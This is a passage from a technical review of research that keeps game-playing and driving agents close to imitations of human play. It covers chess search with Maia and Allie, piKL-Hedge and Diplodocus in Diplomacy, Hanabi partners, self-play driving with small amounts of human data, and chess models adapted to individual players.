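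The gains in playing strength are much larger. With search at c = 1, Maia 1900 still predicts people more accurately than the plain network without search, and it scores 92% in games against that network. Part of this advantage could come from avoiding unlikely blunders that the plain network sometimes samples. But at the same setting, it still scored 93% when both sides strongly favoured their most probable moves.

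### Why stronger players benefit more

The rule derived above predicts this pattern. According to Jacob and colleagues, Maia 1900 plays clearly worse than the players it imitates in all but the fastest games, so there is room for search to make it both stronger and more like them. The weakest Maia networks can play better than the people they imitate when they favour their most probable moves, because averaging over many players removes individual mistakes. Search also helped each network more when the network predicted players rated above its training band.

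The researchers suggest that strong players plan further ahead, and their results for different time limits support this. For players rated 1900, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 1.7 points in games with ten. With 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, it added 2.2 points, though with a standard error of about half a point. For players rated 1500, the gain rose from 0.2 points at three minutes to 0.7 at ten.

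These results don't prove that the search works through the position as a person does. People also make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so a search that only corrected the network's mistakes could produce the same pattern.

### Later chess studies

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gain with Allie. An average of 50 simulations per move added only 0.2 percentage points, with improvements for players rated 2300 and above. Allie predicts people better than Maia even without search, so search may have less to correct. Testing Allie on fast games can't fully explain the smaller gain, since search helped Maia 1900 by about a percentage point in games of similar length.

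Search improved Allie's strength far more. In an online study of 7,483 games against 2,412 people, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 without search against opponents rated about 2500, and at 2528 with a search that ran longer where people would think longer. Against opponents rated about 1100, the same search raised its rating only from 1134 to 1196. An imitation can therefore match more than half of strong players' moves and still lose to them, because a few bad moves can lose a game while barely lowering average accuracy.

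The more recent *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), however, reports that search made predictions much less accurate. With Maia-2 adapted to 16 famous players, adding 100 simulations at c = 1.5 lowered average accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%. A weak pull toward the imitation model is unlikely to explain the drop, because this setting gives a λ of about 0.15, nearly the same as at c = 1 in the earlier study, where search still helped Maia 1900. The cause could be poor value estimates from Maia-2, or a detail such as the value the search assigns to untried moves, but the paper does not test these possibilities.

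Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of style. They grouped moves by the change each makes to the board and compared how often the model and the player made each kind of change. On a scale where zero means identical, search reduced the difference from 0.141 to 0.101. They warn that part of this reduction may come from search smoothing the distribution. The measure also pools all positions, so a model could score well on it while choosing a different move from the player in most of them.

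### piKL-Hedge

Tree search of this kind does not work in Diplomacy, because all players choose their orders at the same time and the value of an order depends on what the others are about to do. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed piKL-Hedge (policy-regularized Hedge). It is based on Hedge, an older method in which each player gradually shifts towards actions that would have done well so far.

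On each turn of the game, it works as follows.

1. A network that imitates people proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The algorithm draws one set of orders for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each player, it calculates what every candidate would have earned against the orders drawn for the others. A value network estimates the resulting positions.
4. It adds these results to a running total for each candidate and updates the policies.
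5. After 512 rounds, it averages each player's policies over all the rounds and draws its own orders from its average.

In round t, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp{ [η · total(a) + t · λ · η · ln τ(a)] / (1 + t · λ · η) },

where η is a learning rate. After many rounds the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible, and the expression approaches τ(a) · exp(average value(a)/λ). This is the anchored-choice formula again, with values that account for the other players' behaviour.

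The small matrix game from the section on imperfect choice shows the effect. Suppose that in the anchor, row players choose Up 70% of the time and column players choose Left 80% of the time, and that λ is 1. Left is worth one point more than Right, so column players shift to 92% Left. Up then becomes less attractive, and row players shift to 55% Up. With uniform anchors, the same calculation gives 52% Up and 73% Left, which is the quantal response equilibrium found earlier.

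One of the two theorems proved about the algorithm is that the KL divergence between the final policy and the anchor is eventually no larger than the range of possible rewards divided by λ. This limit is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 10 nats, which would allow a policy to always choose an action that people choose once in a thousand times.

The other theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. The policies approach a point where neither player could gain more than λ · ln(1/p) by changing only their own policy, where p is the smallest probability in either anchor. If p is 1%, this limit is 0.46 when λ = 0.1 and about 0.005 when λ = 0.001. A stronger pull limits how far the policy can move from human play, but can make it easier to exploit. The theorem doesn't apply to seven-player Diplomacy.

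### Diplomacy and Hanabi results

In the Diplomacy prediction test by Jacob and colleagues, piKL-Hedge with λ = 0.1 had about the same accuracy and log loss as the imitation network. With λ = 0.001, it was less accurate than the imitation network but about 6% more accurate than search without an anchor.

They also played one copy of each program against six copies of the imitation network. Equal strength would give a score of 14.3%.

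| Pull towards the anchor | Score against six imitation networks |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| None (ordinary Hedge) | 46.5% |

A weak pull therefore improved both strength and prediction compared with no pull. The same setting also scored slightly higher than search with no pull in games against a mixture of programs (32.9% vs. 31.3%). This fits the earlier evidence about conventions, since a player who expects others to follow human habits can cooperate with programs that do.

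But no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation did, and the researchers do not explain why Diplomacy differs from chess and Go. One possible reason is that the search looked only one turn ahead, while human plans often run over several turns. Its value estimates may also have missed some of what players were trying to achieve. The researchers report no settings between λ = 0.1 and pure imitation, so a slightly stronger pull toward imitation might have given a small gain.

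The result was similar in Hanabi, the cooperative card game in which unanchored search had made predictions much worse. The useful values of λ are larger in Hanabi because scores go up to 25.

| λ | Accuracy | Average score when both players use the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | slightly above 63.6% | 15.2 |
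| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

The gain in accuracy at λ = 10 is too small to be statistically reliable. But at that setting the model played about as well as the people in the training data, whose games had an average score of 15.9. The imitation alone, with moves sampled from its policy, played much worse. The rule about matching people's average results would therefore predict the best predictions at λ = 10, although the rule concerns log loss and this test measured accuracy.

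### The human data behind the anchors

Jacob and colleagues say that each Maia network learned from roughly 10 million games (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give 12 million). The Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games and the Hanabi network from about 236,000 games. The researchers did not train any anchor on a smaller part of its data to see how much accuracy it lost or how far search could make up for the loss.

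In Go, training on human games improved prediction accuracy far more than search did. The imitation network was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the best self-play networks, and adding search raised its accuracy by less than one point.

The networks also got more out of each game by using symmetries in the rules. In Diplomacy, swapping all the units and territories of England and France gives an equivalent game with different names. Each time the training process used a position, it randomly relabelled the seven powers in one of 5,040 possible arrangements. The Hanabi network's training shuffled the five card colours in the same way. Measuring human data by the number of recorded games would miss this extra use.

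Search might help more when human data is scarce. An anchor trained on a few thousand games would probably play much worse than the people it imitated, and search should improve prediction most in that case. Allie gained less from search than Maia 1900 did, which is weak evidence for this because Allie's network was already better.

A value network trained on so few games would also be poor, but a self-play engine could supply the values without any human data. Jacob and colleagues did not try this combination, so their experiments leave a wide range untested between a uniform anchor, which needs almost no human data, and one trained on tens of thousands of games.

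## Self-play training held close to an imitation of human play

Ordinary self-play erases much of what a program has learned about people, but anchoring the program to an imitation of human play throughout training can prevent most of this loss. In the clearest test, on Hanabi, a network trained to imitate people predicted 67% of human moves. Further self-play without an anchor cut this to 33%, while self-play with a strong anchor kept it at 63 to 67% and made the program play much better. No anchored version predicted human moves better than the original network, which needed about 100,000 human games to reach its accuracy.

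### Why training changes the value estimates

The anchored search in the previous section uses a value network that stays fixed. The network's estimate for a position depends on how everyone plays afterwards.

A value network trained on games between imitations of people overestimates how often players will make mistakes. In Diplomacy, for example, some defensive lines hold only if the defender gives accurate orders every turn. Suppose a line has to hold for ten turns. An imitation that finds the right orders 90% of the time will hold it in 35% of games, while a careful player who finds them 99% of the time will hold it in 90%. Ordinary self-play has the opposite problem, because its value network is trained on games in which everyone plays strongly and shares the program's conventions.

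Anchored self-play produces games in which the programs keep human habits but blunder less often. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses such games to train Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy without messages.

### How DiL-piKL works

Diplodocus chooses its orders with DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In games against people, this works like piKL-Hedge except in three respects.

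- The candidate orders come from a policy network trained by anchored self-play, instead of the imitation network.
- In each round, the algorithm draws a new λ for each player, with 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 equally likely. It then draws the player's orders from the anchored-choice policy at that λ.
- After the last round, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001.

The program therefore models the other players as staying fairly close to human play much of the time, while it mostly maximises its own result. Its own λ also varies during the calculation, because the other players do not know how it will play. On the opening turn it uses higher λ values throughout, so that its openings are as varied as human ones.

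Mixing several values of λ also makes the predictions less overconfident about bad moves. Suppose the anchor gives two actions equal probability, and one is worth 0.1 more than the other on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixture and a single λ of 0.038 both give the worse action a probability of 6.7%. If the difference grows to 0.3, the mixture still gives the worse action 1.2%, while the single λ gives it only 0.04%. The mixture therefore has a much lower log loss when a person does make such a mistake.

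### The training loop

Training starts with policy and value networks learned from about 46,000 human games. Copies of the program then play each other, running DiL-piKL on every turn. They choose their actual orders with a randomly drawn λ, so the games include positions from both human-like and strong play.

The value network learns to predict the results expected under the calculated policies, and the policy network learns to reproduce those policies. The updated networks then guide the next games. The anchor and the distribution of λ stay the same, so even long training cannot move the program's conventions far from the anchor's.

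The researchers trained two versions. Diplodocus-High used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1.

### Anchored and unanchored training compared

The researchers tested their programs in games against a mixed population, mostly programs that search with networks trained on human games. All the programs below use the same network design, and an average player would score about 14.3%.

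| Program | Human data at the start | Human influence during self-play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Yes | Anchor for all players | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Yes | Anchor for all players | 28% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU, retrained | Yes | Human-trained network proposes actions | 20% |
| BRBot | Yes | Opponents imitate people | 18% |
| DNVI | Yes | None | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Yes | No self-play | 14% |
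| DORA, retrained | No | None | 13% |

DNVI and Diplodocus both start from networks trained on human games and then learn by self-play. The main difference is that Diplodocus is kept close to an imitation of human play during self-play, and it scores almost twice as high.

These scores measure playing strength, but the researchers also tested how well the agents predicted moves in about 630 held-out human games. As training continued, DORA and DNVI moved away from human play, while Diplodocus-High remained highly accurate as it became stronger. The researchers reported the accuracies only in a plot, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

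Another test separated the effect of training from that of search. Adding DiL-piKL gave little or no improvement over search without an anchor when the networks had learned only from human games, but it helped a great deal when they came from anchored self-play. The self-play networks were therefore essential to Diplodocus's strength.

### The Diplodocus tournament

The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The table gives results for the four programs and the highest-rated person. The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings, adjusted for the strength of the opponents and the country played.

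| Participant | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25% | 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other player with more than two games. Two people scored higher, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game. The researchers acknowledge that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer.

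Three expert players also reviewed anonymised games. Each chose one version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and one as the most human-like, but in both cases they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

### Cicero and DipLLM

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended anchored planning to games in which players exchange messages. Its program, Cicero, used an archive of about 125,000 human games, about 40,000 of which included messages.

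Cicero's anchor predicts each player's orders from the conversation as well as the board. Planning then adjusts these predictions according to how much each order would benefit the player. If an opponent promises to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, planning raises the predicted probability of an attack. This can correct an imitation model that gives too much weight to promises.

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model on Diplomacy games generated by DipNet, the earlier imitation network. They used piKL-Hedge, with DipNet as the anchor, to calculate which orders the model should learn to favour. In a mixed population where no program used search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%.

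Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much data as Cicero. This figure compares numbers of computer-generated games, and they estimated Cicero's total from the computing hardware it used. It does not show that DipLLM needed less human data, because DipNet had learned from a large archive of human games and the language model from human text. The main experiments also measured how well DipLLM played, not how well it predicted people.

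### Hanabi players of different skill

Hu, Wu and colleagues used a similar approach to build a Hanabi partner called piKL3 in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). They began with a network that imitated the play in about 235,000 games from the site BoardGameArena and improved it in three steps.

1. **Model players of different skill (piKL-IL).** Anchored search generated 250,000 new games, with each player's λ drawn from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. A new network learned to imitate these games, with the centre of the range as an input.
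2. **Train a partner for them.** Another network learned by reinforcement learning to score well with the simulated players. A weak pull towards the original imitation discouraged it from exploiting flaws in the simulation that real people do not share.
3. **Search during play.** A final search stayed close to this partner's policy but could overrule serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

When the simulated players played together, their average score rose from 21.8 at λ = 10 to 22.7 at λ = 1. The original imitation scored 19.7, and the people in the training data averaged 15.9. The simulated players therefore seem to represent average to very strong play better than weak play. Hu and colleagues did not test whether these simulated players predict real players of different skill levels. In the earlier Hanabi experiments, lowering λ in this range made predictions of the general population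 less accurate, though it might improve predictions of strong players.

The researchers tested piKL3 with 56 people of mixed ability, who each played one game with it, one with a human expert, and one with a simpler program trained to be the best partner for the original imitation. They averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the simpler program, and 14.5 with the experts. The difference between the two programs is well within the margin of error.

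In a second experiment, expert players averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 points over 111 games with the simpler program. They achieved perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the simpler program. These differences are suggestive but not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not test the three steps separately, so how much the simulated players contributed is unknown.

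### How strong the anchor needs to be

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, measured directly how anchored self-play affects prediction. They trained an imitation network on Hanabi games from the site hanab.live, where players follow a shared and documented set of conventions. They then trained copies of it by self-play to minimise

(1 − w) · (self-play loss) + w · D(τ ‖ π),

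where τ is the imitation, π is the policy in training, and w is the weight of the anchor. With the anchor first in the KL divergence, the penalty is largest when the policy neglects actions that people take. The driving policies in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the subject of the next section, use the same penalty.

| Anchor weight w | Accuracy | Log loss | Perfect games in self-play |
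|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 7.39 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 1.37 | 5% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0.73 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0.55 | 36% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.47 | 23% |
| Imitation alone | 67.4% | 0.47 | – |

All these programs started from the same human-trained network, so the first row shows how much of that training self-play can erase. The program in that row has a far worse log loss than the 3.0 of a uniform guess among 20 actions, because it assigns very high probability to moves that people do not play. Even a weight of 0.08 prevents most of this damage. A weight of 0.20 lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and produces perfect games most often.

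The other log losses are lower than one would expect from the accuracies. These losses may include turns when a player can only wait, so they are best compared only with each other.

### Human data behind each system

| System | Human games |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus | about 46,000 |
| Cicero | about 125,000, including about 40,000 with messages |
| DipLLM | no new games, but its anchor learned from a large archive |
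| piKL3 | about 235,000 for training |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, full data | 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, limited data | 1,000 two-player and 1,000 three-player for training |

The Diplodocus total is larger than the amount of data that shaped its anchor policy, because training skipped the orders of the lower-rated half of players. Hu and colleagues describe the need for large amounts of human data as the main limitation of their method, but they did not test smaller amounts. Dizdarević and colleagues compared two amounts, although they also changed some network settings. The next table gives their two-player results. The last column is the average score with stand-ins for human partners, which were programs trained by anchored self-play on the full data.

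| Method | Human games | Accuracy | Log loss | Score with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 0 | – | 1.33 | 21.0 |
| Best partner for the imitation | 1,000 | 25% | 10.96 | 19.4 |
| Anchored self-play | 1,000 | 40% | 0.97 | 12.8 |
| Imitation | 1,000 | 46% | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| Anchored self-play | about 100,000 | 63% | 0.54 | 22.8 (with each other) |
| Imitation | about 100,000 | 67% | 0.48 | – |

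In Hanabi, a hundred times as much human data raised the imitation's accuracy by 21 percentage points, or about 3 points per doubling. In chess, doubling datasets of tens of millions of games added 1 point or less. Limiting the Hanabi data to 1,000 games therefore made predictions much less accurate. Self-play anchored to the imitation lowered accuracy by 6 points with the small dataset and 4 with the large one, though a stronger anchor might have reduced the loss.

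The limit affected cooperation much less. Off-belief learning, a self-play method that discourages players from giving hints arbitrary meanings, used no human data, yet it scored higher with the stand-ins than any method trained on 1,000 games. It predicted human moves less well than the imitation trained on those games. The program trained as the imitation's best partner also cooperated well, but its log loss was by far the worst in the table. So a program can be a good partner for human-like players and still predict their moves badly.

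## The driving experiment that varied the amount of human data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained simulated cars by self-play, using anchors trained on 10 minutes to 30 hours of human driving. With 30 minutes of data, the cars caused a third as many collisions with recorded human traffic as without an anchor, and more data did not clearly reduce collisions further. But the anchors kept getting better at predicting human actions as their data grew, and an imitation model trained on 52 days of data matched human driving most closely.

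### The training method

The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings by the self-driving car company. It contains about 500,000 9-second training scenarios. Training had two stages.

1. **Fitting the anchor.** The researchers took 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenarios and used only the path of the Waymo car, which an expert was driving by hand. This gave about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. A network learned to predict the car's movement in each tenth of a second from its surroundings.
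2. **Self-play.** A new network, starting from random weights, controlled all the road users in up to 50,000 scenarios. It earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Self-play minimised

(self-play loss) + λ · D(τ ‖ π),

where τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training, and λ is 0.075. The researchers calculated the penalty in the situations that the policy reached during self-play, which often differed from those in the recordings.

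The anchor comes first in the KL divergence, as it did in Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi experiments. The piKL method for Diplomacy uses the opposite order, D(π ‖ τ). With the anchor first, the driving policy has to keep some probability on everything that is likely under the anchor. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for this reason.

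### Collisions with recorded traffic

The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new scenarios. The policy drove the Waymo car while everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the car was moving towards something in front of it.

The comparison model was SMART, a leading imitation network for traffic. The researchers trained versions of it on the same four amounts of data. They also tested a published version that had been trained on the full dataset and then trained further in simulation.

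| Human driving data | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: all collisions | Self-play: left the road | Imitation (SMART): at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | – | 1.6% |

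The margins of error for at-fault collisions in self-play are 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, so the results for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are indistinguishable. Imitation alone needed far more data, because a policy trained only by imitation makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the recorded drivers never faced, where it has no examples to follow. Self-play gives a policy plenty of experience in such situations.

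Ten minutes of data did not clearly help. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Some of these extra collisions may be artefacts of the test, because a recorded driver can't brake for a slower car ahead. The 10-minute anchor was also a poor model of human driving (see its log loss below).

Anchoring also made at-fault collisions less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23% without an anchor to 2% with one. The 2% appears to be a single collision.

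### Harder scenarios and traffic that reacts

Most recorded scenarios require little interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies on the 200 in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often. With 30 minutes or more of human data, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of these tests, still roughly half the 4.9% rate for self-play without an anchor. The paper also claims that anchored policies kept the same lead over imitation, but this does not hold for the version of SMART trained on all the data, which had a rate of 2.7%.

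Replayed traffic is also an imperfect substitute for people, because a human driver will usually brake if a car cuts in, but a recorded car will carry on. Policies trained directly against recordings caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than any anchored policy's. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate was 0.8 to 1.2%. A low collision rate in replay can therefore come from learning to avoid traffic that never responds.

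Self-play without human data can cause the opposite problem, because the other cars in training may be too cooperative. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured a similar weakness in 1,000 highly interactive scenarios. Their self-play driver scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 among simple rule-based drivers, and 38.8 among recorded drivers. Recorded drivers don't react to other cars, but that probably explains only part of the drop, because the score also fell among the rule-based drivers, which do react.

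Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies with rule-based drivers. In the 200 hard scenarios, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without an anchor, 2.8% with 30 minutes of data, 3.6% with 3 hours and 2.2% with 30 hours. The benefit of the anchor is smaller and less consistent here than in replay. None of these tests involved a person driving in response to the policy, so it remains uncertain how well the policies would share a road with people.

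### How human the driving looks

Without an anchor, the cars reached their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with one. The recorded drivers took up to 9 seconds. The cars had an incentive to hurry because the training algorithm values a reward 1% less for every 0.1-second step of delay, which makes arriving in 38 steps worth 30% more than arriving in 64.

Most of the unanchored policy's position error was therefore along the route. On average, it was 13.33 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver and 2.39 metres to the side. The anchor reduced these errors to 5.56 and 1.27 metres. The anchored policy's timing was much more human, but its position along the route was still off by more than a car's length on average.

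The researchers also used the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. The score compares each recording with many simulated versions of the same scene. It is higher when the recorded values of features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and position on the road are common in the simulations. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but scores in practice span a narrower range. In Wang and colleagues' tests in Singapore, random driving scored 0.41 and a close reproduction of the recorded driving scored 0.81.

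Self-play without an anchor scored 0.680. Thirty minutes of human data raised this to 0.725, and further data did not improve it. SMART, the best imitation model, scored 0.755 when trained on the full dataset, so 30 minutes of data closed 60% of the gap between unanchored self-play and SMART.

Even 0.725 probably overstates how well the policy would predict drivers on a real road, because the researchers gave it each car's destination, taken from the end of the recording. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official challenge gives models the map and the earlier movements but no destination. Someone watching a car approach a junction often doesn't know whether it will turn, and that may be the most important thing to predict.

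### Compatibility and prediction

The collision results mainly measure compatibility, or how well a policy can share the road with human drivers. The researchers also tested each anchor on human driving left out of its training data, which gives a separate learning curve for prediction. In the next table, accuracy is the share of movements the anchor predicted exactly, apparently averaged over forward movement, sideways movement and turning.

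| Human driving data | Anchor's accuracy | Anchor's log loss | At-fault collisions after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23.4% | 15.68 | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 36.1% | 5.27 | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 48.2% | 1.64 | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 52.8% | 1.27 | 0.8% |

The 10-minute anchor's very high log loss suggests that it often made confident predictions that were wrong. As the data increased from 30 minutes to 30 hours, accuracy rose by nearly 17 percentage points, or about 3 per doubling. That is close to the rate for imitation in Hanabi between 1,000 and 100,000 games. At-fault collisions in the driving experiment did not decrease over the same 30-minute to 30-hour range.

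Compatibility may need less data than prediction because a few general habits achieve most of it, such as driving at a moderate speed, leaving more space and giving way at junctions. The researchers noticed these differences when they watched the anchored policies drive. A careful driver can also leave room for several things another car might do without knowing which is coming, whereas prediction requires estimating how likely each one is.

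Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the quality of the anchor limits the realism score. But the anchor improved greatly between 30 minutes and 30 hours of human data while realism stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. The reward for arriving, or too weak a pull towards the anchor, could have kept the policy from using what the better anchors had learned. All the reported results use the same λ, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

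An earlier driving system also gained little from better anchors. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to large imitation models trained on Waymo data, with the arguments of the KL divergence in the same order as in piKL. Its policy scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for CAT-K, the imitation model used as its anchor. With a much weaker anchor, which scored 0.636, the policy still reached 0.732. A poor imitation model can apparently steer self-play towards human habits almost as well as a good one. But SPACeR's policy predicted actual paths less accurately than CAT-K did. In the closest of several simulations of each scene, it was off by 4.1 metres on average, compared with 1.5 metres for CAT-K.

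The 2026 experiment did not report how accurately the finished policies predicted individual human actions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) reported this accuracy for an earlier version of the method. With 651 possible actions, the imitation matched 5.6% of human actions, anchored self-play matched 3.3%, and unanchored self-play matched 0.2%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. These figures are low partly because each simulated car drifted away from the recorded path, after which the recorded action might no longer make sense. The test also used the scenarios that had supplied the anchor's data, which favours the imitation. Still, the ranking is the same as in Hanabi, where anchored self-play preserved much of the imitation's accuracy but did not exceed it.

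### Scenario data as uncounted human data

The figure of 30 minutes covers only the driving that trained the anchor. Self-play also used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenarios, or 125 hours of recordings. The destinations show where people chose to go, and the starting positions show which side of the road they drive on and how much space they leave. The policy in the "None" row of the collision table had all this information, so it still used human data.

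An appendix to the 2026 paper reports an experiment that varied the number of scenarios. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate in ordinary traffic fell from 14% with 10 scenarios to 0.7% with 50,000. The table gives the rates for the 200 hard scenarios.

| Scenarios used in self-play | No anchor | 30-minute anchor | 3-hour anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
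| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The anchor helped at every size, but the number of scenarios mattered far more. With only 100 scenarios, even the better anchored policy caused a collision in 18% of tests. In the appendix, unanchored self-play with 50,000 scenarios caused collisions in 0.5 to 1% of ordinary tests, but the main results give 2.1%. If the lower figure were right, the anchor would bring little benefit in ordinary traffic, though results on the hard scenarios suggest that the benefit is real.

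Cornelisse and Vinitsky's earlier study also used 30 minutes of driving, but it ran self-play in only 200 scenarios and for 140 million steps. In replay tests, its anchor reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7%. The 2026 study used the same amount of driving data and had a collision rate of 2.0%. The tests differ, since the earlier one had the policy control a randomly chosen vehicle, but a difference this large suggests that how much 30 minutes of human driving data helps depends heavily on the scenarios and simulated experience used with it.

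The comparison with imitation also depends on what counts as data. Cornelisse and colleagues say their method needs 2,500 times less human data than comparable imitation, 30 minutes instead of 52 days. The 52 days include only data from the Waymo cars. The full version of SMART also learned from the other road users, and counting them raises the ratio to about 12,500. Counting the recordings that supplied the scenarios for Cornelisse and colleagues' method lowers it to about 10.

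More scenarios could help by adding a greater variety of roads or by showing more of where people drive. The experiment increased both together, so it can't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues' work suggests that roads matter more. They trained a model to imitate human driving in Boston, then continued training it with anchored self-play on a map of Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. A simple program placed the cars and chose their destinations without using recordings from Singapore. The share of cars that reached their destinations rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, and realism rose from 0.680 to at least 0.757. A model trained to imitate driving in 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore scored 0.701 for realism. Adding those recordings to anchored self-play brought only a modest further improvement.

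Recorded starting positions and destinations may therefore be largely replaceable. The human driving data behind the anchor was harder to replace, since self-play without it on the Singapore map reached a lower realism score. But that self-play used a very simple reward, and a more detailed reward can supply some of the missing knowledge. SHRED used no recorded driving in training, but its designers rewarded pedestrians for keeping to pavements and crossings, and cyclists for riding near the edge of the road. Its realism score in the 2023 version of the challenge was 0.631, and it fell to 0.604 when all road users had the same rewards and physical dynamics. As with the formulas of imperfect choice, some of the knowledge about people came from the designers, so it isn't included in a count of recorded hours.

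## Adapting a model to one person from a few games

A chess model can adapt to one player from about 20 of that player's games if it has already trained on millions of games by other people. In the main test, adaptation raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly by nearly 2 percentage points. An older method gains up to 5 points but needs thousands of games from the player. Predicting a player's moves is much harder than identifying the player from them, and a model can be very good at identifying players without getting much better at predicting their moves.

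### Fine-tuning a whole network on one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) took the most direct approach, which was to continue training the whole Maia network for players rated 1900 on one person's blitz games. They did this for 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games each, and for samples of 40 players with shorter records. The table compares the individual models with the unadapted Maia network nearest to each player's rating.

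| Games played (at least) | Median games used for training | Nearest Maia | Individual model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Later papers usually say that this method needs 5,000 games per player. But the players in the 5,000-game group contributed a median of only 2,432 games to training, so the break-even point is probably between 1,200 and 2,400 training games, and few people have played that many.

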